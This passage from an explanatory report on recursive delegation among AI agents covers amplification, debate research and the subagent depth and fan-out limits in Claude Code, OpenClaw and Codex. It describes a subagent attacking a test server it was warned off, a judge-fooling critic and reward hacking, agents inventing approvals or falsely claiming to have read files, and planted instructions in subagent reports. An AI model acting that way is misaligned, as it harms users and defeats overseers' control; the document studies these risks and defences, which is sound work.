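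Computers correct errors by repeating a calculation and taking the majority result, which works because a calculation has one right answer. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies of an agent cannot tell that the others' answers are good, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. Voting is also harder on long jobs, because three copies may have three different plans. Once the system takes one copy's first step, the other two may not know how to continue, so the copies need to agree on a plan first. That discussion leaves less time for the task, and a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could still sway the choice of plan.

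Reliability amplification therefore reduces a system's capability somewhat, while ordinary amplification makes it somewhat less reliable. Together they make progress only if each round of amplification adds more capability than the system loses in restoring its reliability. Christiano thought it plausible but far from certain that this would happen.

The vote also depends on failures being random. On a question that each copy has a 60% chance of getting wrong, the majority of three independent copies is wrong 65% of the time. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. He proposed splitting the work so finely that no node receives a message large enough to manipulate it. Two of the objections below concern the drawbacks of splitting work this finely.

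### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five kinds of puzzle with known answers. In one, the model is given how a shuffle rearranges 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. The item's position after 40 shuffles can be found by asking where it is after 20, and then where an item in that position would be after another 20. The other puzzles involved tracing a variable through a list of assignments, adding up a function's values over a pattern of inputs, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding which tree in a forest contains a given point.

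A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. It could look up single facts, such as where one shuffle sends an item, and always received the correct answer. When the copies' answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, it could return a question mark instead of a guess.

The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed much less outside help. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used the splitting program between 6,000 (for tracing variables) and 24,000 times (for distances in a network).

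On the shuffling puzzle, the researchers also tracked accuracy by depth. The model was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate than the model was on questions one level easier, because the team needed several of those questions answered correctly at once. These losses stayed small enough for the loop to work. It probably helped that the program could check some answers against the facts, and that training moved on to larger puzzles only when the model matched at least 85% of its targets.

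This is good evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside score, provided that the questions are always split correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it did not show whether people can split real questions, which later researchers tested with people and language models. It also could not show whether intentions survive the loop, because it used a hand-written program that had none.

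### Whether small exchanges can carry large thoughts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted in 2018 that short efforts add up to deep understanding. He supposed that each copy knows arithmetic and works for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. He asked how any number of them, passing messages, could invent an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He could see them doing it only by carrying out a procedure that none of them understood, like the man in John Searle's thought experiment who answers letters in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language.

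In that case the copies' good intentions would have no effect, because the copies couldn't apply them to a plan they didn't understand. An agent near the bottom of the security review has a milder version of this problem, since it can trace where a file name comes from without knowing whether the answer will help somebody fix the vulnerability or exploit it.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, in which part of a system searches hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them in ways that don't introduce it. He thought researchers should investigate whether such a system could reach calculus and beyond by experimenting on simpler tasks.

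Yudkowsky also worried about flaws in the copies. An exact imitation of a person would have only that person's motives, but he thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming the person. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that imitates an old master well enough to fool a scholar than one that beats the master. Real copies would therefore have oddities, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect a large system built from them, which would itself be copied inexactly in the next round, to stay close to the original.

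Christiano didn't expect exact imitation either. He was relying on a more capable overseer with some insight into the weaker model's reasoning, so that errors would make the model less competent but not hostile. He called this a hard problem. His approach makes the safety argument depend heavily on inspecting models, which the 2018 experiments did not attempt.

### Whether the tree is a bureaucracy

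John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that HCH was an infinite bureaucracy and would fail as real ones do. He thought most bureaucrats were decent people trying to help, so filling the tree with well-meaning copies would solve little. The hard part, in his view, is dividing the work well and explaining each part to someone who doesn't know the rest. As an example, he said that a lawyer and a business owner working together usually write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law, even though people have had centuries and strong financial incentives to solve this problem.

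Wentworth also expected persuasive messages to spread whether or not they were true. Someone deep in the tree might ignore the assigned question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, each reader passes it up. A larger tree produces more such messages, and the most compelling of them prevail.

Christiano and colleagues had already answered part of this. They argued that ten copies that do only 10% better than one still give the model something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another when a job is hard to do in parallel, and they have no conflicting interests. Wei Dai added that economists' explanations of waste in organisations depend on members wanting different things. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal.

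Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, pointed out that one model fills every place in the tree. Its designers can therefore develop an elaborate way of cooperating once and have every copy follow it, whereas a company has to teach each employee. Wentworth accepted this difference and replied that anyone relying on the advantage should put it at the centre of the proposal and test it.

The low bar of 10% deals with the complaint that delegation is inefficient, but it helps less with questions that nobody can usefully split. Wentworth thinks that one such question among the many subproblems of alignment could be enough to make the method fail.

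### What each node can understand

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One danger he listed was that some important parts of thinking might be too large to learn safely from a person but impossible to split safely. Wei Dai won $5,000 for a similar argument.

A good translator knows more about a language than they can explain, and uses much of that knowledge only when reading whole sentences. Wei Dai argued that being helpful depends on similar knowledge. People work out what a request means, or what its author would mind, from a sense of one another that they cannot spell out as rules. Nodes that see only small, common messages would lose access to that sense, so they would take requests too literally and fail to notice when a sentence was ambiguous.

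Christiano accepted that splitting would take some abilities away from the nodes. He suggested that the whole system could recover them by consulting outside texts or people, and he regarded most misunderstandings as failures of competence. Wei Dai then questioned what the tree contributed, since developers could train a model directly on those sources. Taking in large pieces of information from people would also bring back the risk of manipulation that the small messages were meant to prevent.

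Eric Langlois won $3,000 for showing why keeping messages small might not make the system secure. Nodes that are each too limited to be misled can still carry out almost any computation together, so a hostile input could work as a program that the whole tree runs. Limiting what each node sees also makes it harder for any of them to notice the attack.

### How today's orchestrators differ

In amplification, the person or a model trained on that person's decisions decides how to split each question and combine the answers. In the security review, the orchestrator splits the work according to its general training, and the developer's judgement enters only through the text given to the top agent. She could make the decisions herself at all 31 nodes that delegate, but at ten minutes each that would take more than five hours. Without her judgement at those nodes, or a tested imitation of it, the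 inductive argument doesn't apply to the review.

Mistakes also have different consequences. The tree in amplification produces questions and answers for training, so developers have a chance to find a bad example before anyone relies on the model. In the security review, the bottom agent's attack commands reach the test server immediately. Amplification also adds depth one round at a time, so developers can examine each layer before building on it, whereas a coding agent can start three layers of agents on a job that nobody has run before.

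In the 2018 experiments, every copy of the model could read the whole context, and only the program that did the splitting was confined to fragments. In most coding agents, the subagents see only a fragment. If the security review had followed the experimental design, the agent that tried the attack could have read the developer's warning. A fork in Claude Code comes closest to that design, but each copy of the conversation takes up part of a context window.

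An orchestrator has some advantages. It can do a job itself if the job splits badly, and it leaves a record of how it divided the work. Christiano and colleagues expected the amplified model to discard the person's method and find its own, since solving a problem as a whole is often much more efficient than solving it in pieces. The developer can search 155 transcripts for the address of the test server, but a model that had learned to do the review in one step would leave her no transcripts of delegated work to search.

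## Experiments with splitting tasks and arguments into trees

The puzzles in the 2018 amplification experiments had known answers and a program that always split them correctly, but most work that people delegate has neither. Researchers have since split work on novels, film reviews, physics arguments and a million-move game into trees, to find out how far people can trust the overall result when each person or model sees only a small part.

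### Summarising a book from the bottom up

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, and the books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until a single summary remained, usually three levels above the passages. For each summary, its input also included as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit.

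People supplied the training signal by writing summaries for some nodes and choosing the better of two model-written summaries for others. They didn't need to know the book, because they judged each summary only against the text the model was given. Reading a passage took about two and a half minutes, and comparing two summaries took another minute and a half. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it another hour, so a training example for a whole book would have taken over 50 times as long as one for a single node.

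To test the finished summaries, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The book summaries also scored well below the summaries at individual nodes, which the raters had judged only against their immediate input.

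Some errors could not be detected from inside a node. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model saw only that passage and described a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A rater with the same passage would have had little reason to object. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. A clue in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter, and a slowly growing resentment may consist of details that are each too small for any chapter summary. If the bottom nodes leave out such details, the nodes above cannot restore them.

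Training did little to correct this. It rewarded the model for each node's summary separately, so the model was not penalized at a node for an omission that spoiled the final summary. Summaries higher in the tree were also harder to judge, because raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let raters and the model consult the original text, but the model's context window was too short for that.

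In a small side test, they put a question about the book into the instructions for every node. The final output answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The researchers marked the answers themselves, and the method requires rereading the whole book for each question. Still, the result suggests that an orchestrator should tell every subagent what the final report is for, as well as what to read.

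Today's models can read most novels at once, but the same problem arises with codebases too large for a context window. The tree lets an overseer trace an odd statement in the final summary down through the levels to the passage it came from, though this doesn't help with anything the summary leaves out.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Summaries can be partly good, so these ratings don't show whether people who each see one part can catch a definite falsehood. The research organisation Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), using people and no AI. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then argued for it using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against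 it.

Without seeing the review, each judge looked at a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

Ought analysed 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges saw full trees, which had about four steps on average, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true. It also rejected 14 true claims. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, to keep false claims out. With another plausible setting, only about 60% of the accepted claims were true. Trees with subclaims did not clearly outperform arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim.

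Nine false claims passed at that second setting, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked a gap in the evidence. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Each looked relevant, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which made it hard to show that evidence was missing. The same difficulty arises with a payments reviewer that skips half its files.

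In other cases, the evidence existed but was spread too widely. A claim that a film was about high-school activists was based on the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Remarks elsewhere in the review suggested that the characters were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation showed this clearly.

Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better, but the rule that every step must pass makes that difficult. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, and do so independently, a sound argument passes 66% of the time if it has four steps and only 12% if it has 20. Lowering the standard for each step would let through more sound arguments, but also more false ones. The experiment is also weak evidence about arguments in general, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees.

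### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An expert who had read the review could see what was wrong with Ought's false claims, but Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), described false arguments whose flaws even experts could not find. They were testing debate, a proposed training method in which two AIs defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The debaters split a claim into parts, pick one part they disagree about, split that again, and continue until the judge can settle one small question. The hope was that an honest debater would always pick the faulty part, so that the judge could trust a huge argument after checking one path through it.

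The researchers had people debate physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

Their simplest illustration uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no one knows a quick way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. At least one of those statements must be false. If an honest debater could always tell which one, they could find the factors, and a widely used encryption system is secure only if finding such factors is infeasible.

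A debater can also use a general recipe to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as not, and asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false and the second counts as true in formal logic. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and it is equally likely to be either. The debater can then defend both assertions in the same way with new statements. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, one of which is false.

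The calculation is similar for wider trees. Suppose every claim rests on five others, the tree has three levels below the main claim, and one of the 125 claims at the bottom is false. That claim undermines the one it supports, which undermines the one above, so at each level one branch in five leads towards the flaw. If nobody can tell which branch it is, a judge who follows one branch per level reaches the flaw with probability

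1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125, or 0.8%.

With *q* branches at each of *d* levels, a random path has a 1/*q*ᵈ chance of reaching the flaw. The judge would need 373 debates, each following a fresh random path, to have a 95% chance of catching it. Reading all 125 claims would take less work. The security review has the same structure, with 125 agents in its bottom layer. A developer who opens the least convincing report at each level will find a wrong one only if it also makes the reports above it look less convincing.

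Judges cannot reject every long argument of this kind, because honest ones look much the same. In both cases, one debater says every step is probably right, the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and the judge finds no mistake in the steps they check. In the honest arguments that the researchers mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

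Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. They expected the problem to also limit amplification. If a question is split into parts the model cannot answer, a wrong final answer may look just like a right one until somebody inspects the whole tree.

### Betting on where the flaw lies

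*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that part. At the bottom of the tree, a person decides whether the last part is true. The prover wins or loses the difference between the truth, counted as 1 or 0, and the estimator's probability. Smaller bets along the way depend on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

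Suppose one part in five is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each part an 80% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that the figure is too low, it gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 the fifth time, so its average gain is

4/5 × 0.2 − 1/5 × 0.8 = 0.

Betting that the figure is too high also yields zero on average. A prover therefore earns nothing from a flaw it can't locate. In ordinary debate, the same flaw would usually have won the prover the argument.

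The guarantee has two halves. In a tree of *d* levels, an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. The number *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of its answers that are right)/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*,

where *η* is an allowance that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. The first term comes from an opening payment that the prover receives when its answer matches one drawn at random from the estimator's opening probabilities. A prover that is right half the time can thus earn only about half as much as one that is always right, which gives training a reason to favour correct answers.

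Fragility is defined by a number *ρ*. If the answer to each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. For example, the conclusion might be that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A critic has to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to reverse that majority, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs all *q* of its parts to be right, one error is enough to make it wrong, so *ρ* equals *q*.

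That matters because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as *ρ*ᵈ. Over three levels, a *ρ* of 2 gives 8, and a *ρ* of 5 gives 125, as before. The claim "This code has no security hole" holds only if all its parts hold, so the new rules offer little help with the developer's main question. They suit conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive.

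The guarantee also assumes that the honest prover can answer every question in its own tree, that the human judgement at the bottom is right, and that training converges to a point where the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover. Even then, it holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't certify any single answer. If an argument is fragile, the protection against false answers remains, but an honest prover may lose with a correct argument, which makes the system less capable. For mathematical claims, which are often fragile, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs instead.

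Wide trees also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³𐞥, which is 32,768 for five parts and more than a billion for ten. The first version's definition of fragility caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train models under these rules. They started both the prover and the estimator from a model with one billion parameters and gave them multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Stronger models judged the claims at the bottom of the tree. Training did not produce truthful reasoning. Either the provers learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, or the two settled into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's ideal players and what gradual training can find, and say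 that scale alone does not explain the failure, but scale is hard to rule out with models this small. The result does show that a method with the right incentives in theory can still fail in training.

A simpler form of debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe work at Google DeepMind in which one model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a third judged it. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose higher and then levelled off, closing about 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers.

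The critic found real mistakes, but it also wrote in capitals and told the judge that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In early trials with no limit on the length of its criticisms, it fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed, so the researchers had to impose one. A length limit may also exclude some valid criticism. The solutions were not split into a tree of claims, so the result provides little evidence about flaws buried several levels down.

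### A million steps with a vote at each

Debate saves the judge work by leaving most of the tree unexamined. A system called MAKER instead checks every step, but makes the steps so small that checking each one takes little work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks.

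MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. The system generates new answers for each step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes that answer on.

To see how reliable this is, suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Any run of votes that the right answer wins contains some number *w* of wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones. Its probability is

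*p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ.

Now swap every right vote in that run for a wrong one, and every wrong vote for a right one. The result is a run that the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*ʷ(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first run is [*p*/(1 − *p*)]ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. Since every winning run has such a mirror image, the right answer's chance of winning the vote exceeds the wrong answer's by the same factor. The two chances add up to 1, so the right answer wins with probability

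*p*ᵏ/[*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ] = 1/(1 + [(1 − *p*)/*p*]ᵏ).

For *s* steps in a row to be right, this has to happen *s* times, so the chance of a perfect run is

(1 + [(1 − *p*)/*p*]ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

If each vote is 99% accurate and the task has a million steps, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of no error in a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
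| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one expected error in the whole run. Requiring a lead of four takes a third more votes and removes almost all the remaining risk. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

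Keeping the steps small is also important. If one agent had to make 1,000 moves in a row at 99% accuracy, it would rarely get them all right, and two agents would seldom give identical answers. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the million-step task would then be more than 10,000 times as expensive.

The actual run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that erred about once in a thousand moves when it answered briefly, and required a lead of three votes. MAKER made every move correctly.

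The calculation depends on errors being independent. As in reliability amplification, voting makes results worse on steps where the model is usually wrong. If it chooses the wrong move 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right move in only 23% of cases, and requiring a lead of four does so in 16%. One such step among a million would probably make the run fail. In a trial on 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong in two separate attempts. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

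MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, apparently because the model had become confused. Discarding answers would not help if the fault lay in the task itself. If the agent that tried the attack in the security review had voted with ten copies of itself, none of them would have had the developer's warning, and they might well have agreed to attack the test server.

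Voting also needs answers that can be compared and checked. Two agents that choose the same Hanoi move give identical answers. The strategy also fixes the right move in advance, so the researchers could measure *p* on a sample before paying for the full run. But two good reviews of the same file may have almost no sentences in common. Another model could decide whether they agree, but its errors would affect the vote count. In the security review, voting would suit questions such as whether a given test passes, but would be much less useful for deciding what to test.

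People had also done the planning for MAKER, giving every agent the strategy in its instructions. In a preliminary extension, agents voted on how to split a problem as well as on the answers, and the system showed promise at multiplying large numbers, though arithmetic still has one right answer at every step. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical theory of why splitting a task and cross-checking each part can keep errors close to zero as chains get longer. The paper cites MAKER as a loose match. The theory has a similar limit, since it doesn't cover general debate, in which an agent's message can be persuasive and wrong.

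## Depth and fan-out limits in Claude Code and OpenClaw

MAKER's builders decided in advance how to divide the puzzle and how large a lead an answer needed to win each vote. Coding tools leave most such decisions to the model. Anthropic tells programmers who build on Claude Code that the model chooses when to start subagents and how many, so one request can grow into a tree of subagents that nobody planned. Developers therefore build limits into the software around the model, so that the limits apply whatever the model decides.

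### How Claude Code's limits changed in 2026

Until June 2026, subagents in Claude Code could not start subagents of their own, so there was only one layer of them. Anthropic then allowed nesting to a fixed depth of five (Anthropic, 2026). Its changelog lists five more changes by early August (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 8–12 | Subagents can start subagents, to a depth of five | "to prevent runaway concurrent trees" |
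| July 17 | At most 200 subagents per session | "to stop runaway delegation loops" |
| July 21 | At most 20 running at once | To keep one message from starting an unlimited number of background agents |
| July 21 | Depth of one by default | None |
| July 24 | Depth of three by default | None |
| August 7 | No limit on subagents per session | Long sessions had been refusing new agents |

The default depth went from one to five, back to one, and then to three within about six weeks. The release that set it at three also introduced Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says delegates more readily than earlier models. Under Claude Code's standard instructions, that model should not start subagents unless asked. Anthropic notes that such an instruction only steers the model, and recommends setting the limits as well.

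A developer can raise or lower the depth limit, and setting it to 1 turns nesting off. She can also stop one kind of subagent from delegating by leaving the necessary tool out of its definition. She has less control over which kinds of subagent another subagent can start. If she defines her own main agent, she can list the kinds it may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition.

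### What happens when a tree reaches a limit

Claude Code doesn't give third-layer subagents the tool that starts other agents, so each does all its work itself and returns one summary. A fork at that layer keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to use it. The security review fits this depth limit exactly, because the agent that tries the attack is in the third layer and cannot delegate the job.

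The limit of 20 running subagents would interrupt the same review much earlier. A parent waiting for its children probably still counts as running. If so, the session is full once the orchestrator has started five reviewers and they have started 15 of their 25 verifiers. The other ten attempts fail, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. Until some agent finishes, the 15 verifiers can't start subagents either, so they have to build programs and try attacks themselves or leave the work undone. The review may turn out just as well with fewer handovers, but it differs from what the orchestrator planned, and the developer will learn this only if an agent reports it or she opens a transcript.

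The ultracode effort setting turns off the 20-agent limit for the whole session. Even without it, the count can pass 20, because a fork that the developer starts herself counts toward the limit but always runs, and Claude Code doesn't check the limit when it resumes a finished subagent. Workflows, which are scripts that coordinate dozens or hundreds of agents, have separate limits. By default, the model is advised to keep a workflow under 15 agents, but Claude Code doesn't enforce this.

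A limit on how many agents can run at once also limits the rate of delegation, but not the total. If each subagent took five minutes, a limit of 20 would allow 240 subagents an hour for as long as the session lasted.

The closest substitute for a limit on the total number of subagents is an optional spending cap, which has covered subagents since July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). When estimated spending reaches the cap, Claude Code starts no more subagents and stops those running in the background. If a subagent costs 10 cents on average, a $5 cap permits about 50 of them, though the final bill can be somewhat higher. The cap applies regardless of what the agents are doing, so it could stop one halfway through a change to the code.

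Anyone who defines a subagent can also limit its turns (rounds of the agent's loop). When the subagent reaches the limit, Claude Code marks its output as partial, and the parent can tell it to continue. This is better than the error at 20 agents because the parent can identify which work is incomplete.

### What reaches a subagent and what does not

An ordinary subagent starts with its parent's message, the project's standing instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository's state and any reusable instructions listed in its definition. It also inherits the session's permission settings and most of its tools, and by default it uses its parent's model. If the developer runs the upload reviewer on a cheap model, the agents below it will also use that model unless somebody specifies another.

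An ordinary subagent never receives the earlier conversation, the notes the main agent has saved from past sessions, or the style the developer has chosen for the main agent's answers. Two built-in agents, one for searching code and one for preparing plans, also start without the standing instruction files, to keep research fast and cheap.

Anthropic says it leaves the instruction files out of the two built-in subagents because the main agent still has the files when it reads the results, so most rules need not reach the subagent. That works for rules about results, such as which findings to ignore, but a rule about what an agent must not touch has to reach the agent before it acts. The two built-in subagents have only read-only tools, which limits the harm they can do. However, developers can also switch off the instruction files for their own subagents, including ones that run commands.

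When a rule must reach a subagent, Anthropic advises restating it in the request to delegate. The orchestrator would then see the warning about the test server just as it delegates, though each agent in the chain would still have to pass it on.

The developer can avoid that dependence with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before an agent uses a tool and that can block the action. A hook in her settings also runs inside subagents, so it could reject commands containing the server's address at any layer. It would miss a command that reached the server under another name.

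Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every subagent except a fork. Without that tool, a subagent that can't tell whether the test server holds real data can raise the question only with other agents, unless its next command needs the developer's permission.

### What the developer sees while the tree runs

In the terminal, a panel below the prompt shows the subagents as a tree. If an agent has descendants in the panel, its row shows how many. Opening a row shows that agent's siblings, its direct children and the path back to the main conversation. The developer can read the agent's transcript, send it a message or stop it. When a background subagent needs permission, the permission prompt identifies the subagent.

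If a user stops a subagent in Claude Code, the main agent cannot revive it by sending it a message. Claude Code rejects the message and tells the main agent that the subagent was cancelled. Only the user can make the subagent available again, by writing to it. The main agent can, however, revive a subagent that it stopped itself. Anthropic's manual page gives no rule for the descendants of a subagent that the user stops.

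The panel mainly shows current activity. A subagent's row disappears as soon as it finishes successfully, or 30 seconds after it fails. In November 2026, Anthropic added a list from which the developer can reopen the session's finished subagents. Claude Code deletes the transcripts after 30 days by default, so if customers first complain about the test server five weeks after the review, the best evidence of which agent attacked it may be gone.

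If she opens nothing in an ordinary terminal session, she sees only five of the security review's 155 reports. Each subagent waits for its own subagents before it reports, so only the top layer's reports reach the main conversation. Since July, programs that run Claude Code without a person at the screen have been able to request text from subagents below the first layer as it appears.

### Reports that carry no authority from the user

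A subagent may have read unchecked web pages, files or program output, any of which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. If the subagent copies those instructions into its report, the parent agent might mistake them for the user's. Claude Code therefore adds a header to the report saying that any instructions or claims of approval in it are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user.

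Before the parent reads a report, Claude Code also scans it for text that imitates the software's own messages or the start of a user's turn. It inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text. If the report imitates one of the software's tags or mentions settings that would weaken permission checks, the scan adds a warning line. The scan doesn't delete any text or judge whether it is malicious.

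Models can also invent an approval without an attacker's help. Since July 8, notices of finished background tasks have stated that no human input has occurred. Anthropic explains in its changelog that agents might otherwise act on invented approvals.

Messages from a launcher to its subagent have more weight than reports sent back, because the subagent treats them as normal direction for the task, including corrections along the way. But no message from any agent can answer a pending permission prompt or change a subagent's permission settings. Software enforces that rule, whereas the header on a report is only text and works only if the model reading it takes it into account.

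The header also doesn't protect against false reports of fact. If a payments reviewer claims to have read files that it skipped, the parent receives that claim under the same header as an accurate report.

### OpenClaw's five layers

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and message through chat apps, permits a much larger tree. The October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives defaults of five layers, five active children per agent and eight running children per agent. With five children at every step, the tree contains

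5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents.

An agent can have only five active children by default, so the limit of eight running children has no effect unless someone raises the first limit, which OpenClaw allows up to 20. The depth limit ends the tree at the fifth layer. No default prevents all 3,905 subagents from being active at once, although the computer's memory or the model provider's restrictions probably would.

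In September, OpenClaw still described the limit of eight as a cap for the whole system. That cap would have been reached before the other limits, since only eight of the 3,905 agents could have run at once. The October version applies the limit separately to each agent that starts others. The figure of 3,905 doesn't cap the total number of agents started over time, because a child that finishes makes room for another.

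Agents in the first four layers have tools to start subagents, list them and read their history, but agents in the fifth have none of these. If the operator changes the depth limit, existing agents gain or lose the tools, so the operator can stop a tree of agents from deepening while it runs. In both OpenClaw and Claude Code, the agents furthest from the person cannot delegate but can still act, so they can still do harm.

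Results travel up one layer at a time, and each parent sees only its own children's reports, which it combines into one. A finding from the fifth layer passes through four subagents and the main agent before the user reads it, and each of them can shorten or drop it.

OpenClaw keeps its own record of each subagent's parent instead of relying on what the agents write. Before it lets a subagent use the user's private memory, it checks every link back to the original conversation. If the user has reset a parent in between, the subagent loses access. This is stricter than passing permissions down in messages, because an agent in the middle of the chain can't get past the check through what it writes.

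When a user cancels an orchestrator, OpenClaw also cancels its descendants, and a stop command in the main chat applies to the entire tree below it. In the full tree of 3,905 agents, cancelling one first-layer agent would stop 781, including the agent itself. Resetting a conversation also cancels its unfinished subagents. If any fail to stop, OpenClaw reports the failure before it clears the conversation, so the user can check what is still running and try again. The reset does not delete the subagents' transcripts.

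If the developer ran her review in OpenClaw and became suspicious of the upload reviewer, she could stop it and every agent below it in one action and leave the payments review running. She would not have to find the agent that was attacking the server, but she would still need some reason to be suspicious while the attack was going on.

### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's Codex has the tightest default depth limit of these products. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex allowed one layer of subagents by default and six open threads (agents' running conversations), and it started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. Users could raise the depth limit, but OpenAI advised against it unless they specifically needed recursive delegation. It warned that with a higher limit, a broad instruction to delegate could lead to repeated fan-out, which uses more tokens, takes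 longer and burdens the user's computer. The thread limit would not remove the risks to cost and predictability.

OpenAI's interface for programmers who build their own products has almost the opposite settings. It sets no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents, but by default only three can be active at once across the whole tree. Each subagent's name contains its path, so a person can see how far down the tree an action took place. For example, a tester started by a reviewer appears as "/root/reviewer/tester". A second interface, for hosted agents, allows six active subagents at once by default. It does not stream full transcripts of the agents' conversations, but OpenAI saves each subagent's history for later inspection.

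| Product | Default depth | Default limit on simultaneous agents |
|---|---|---|
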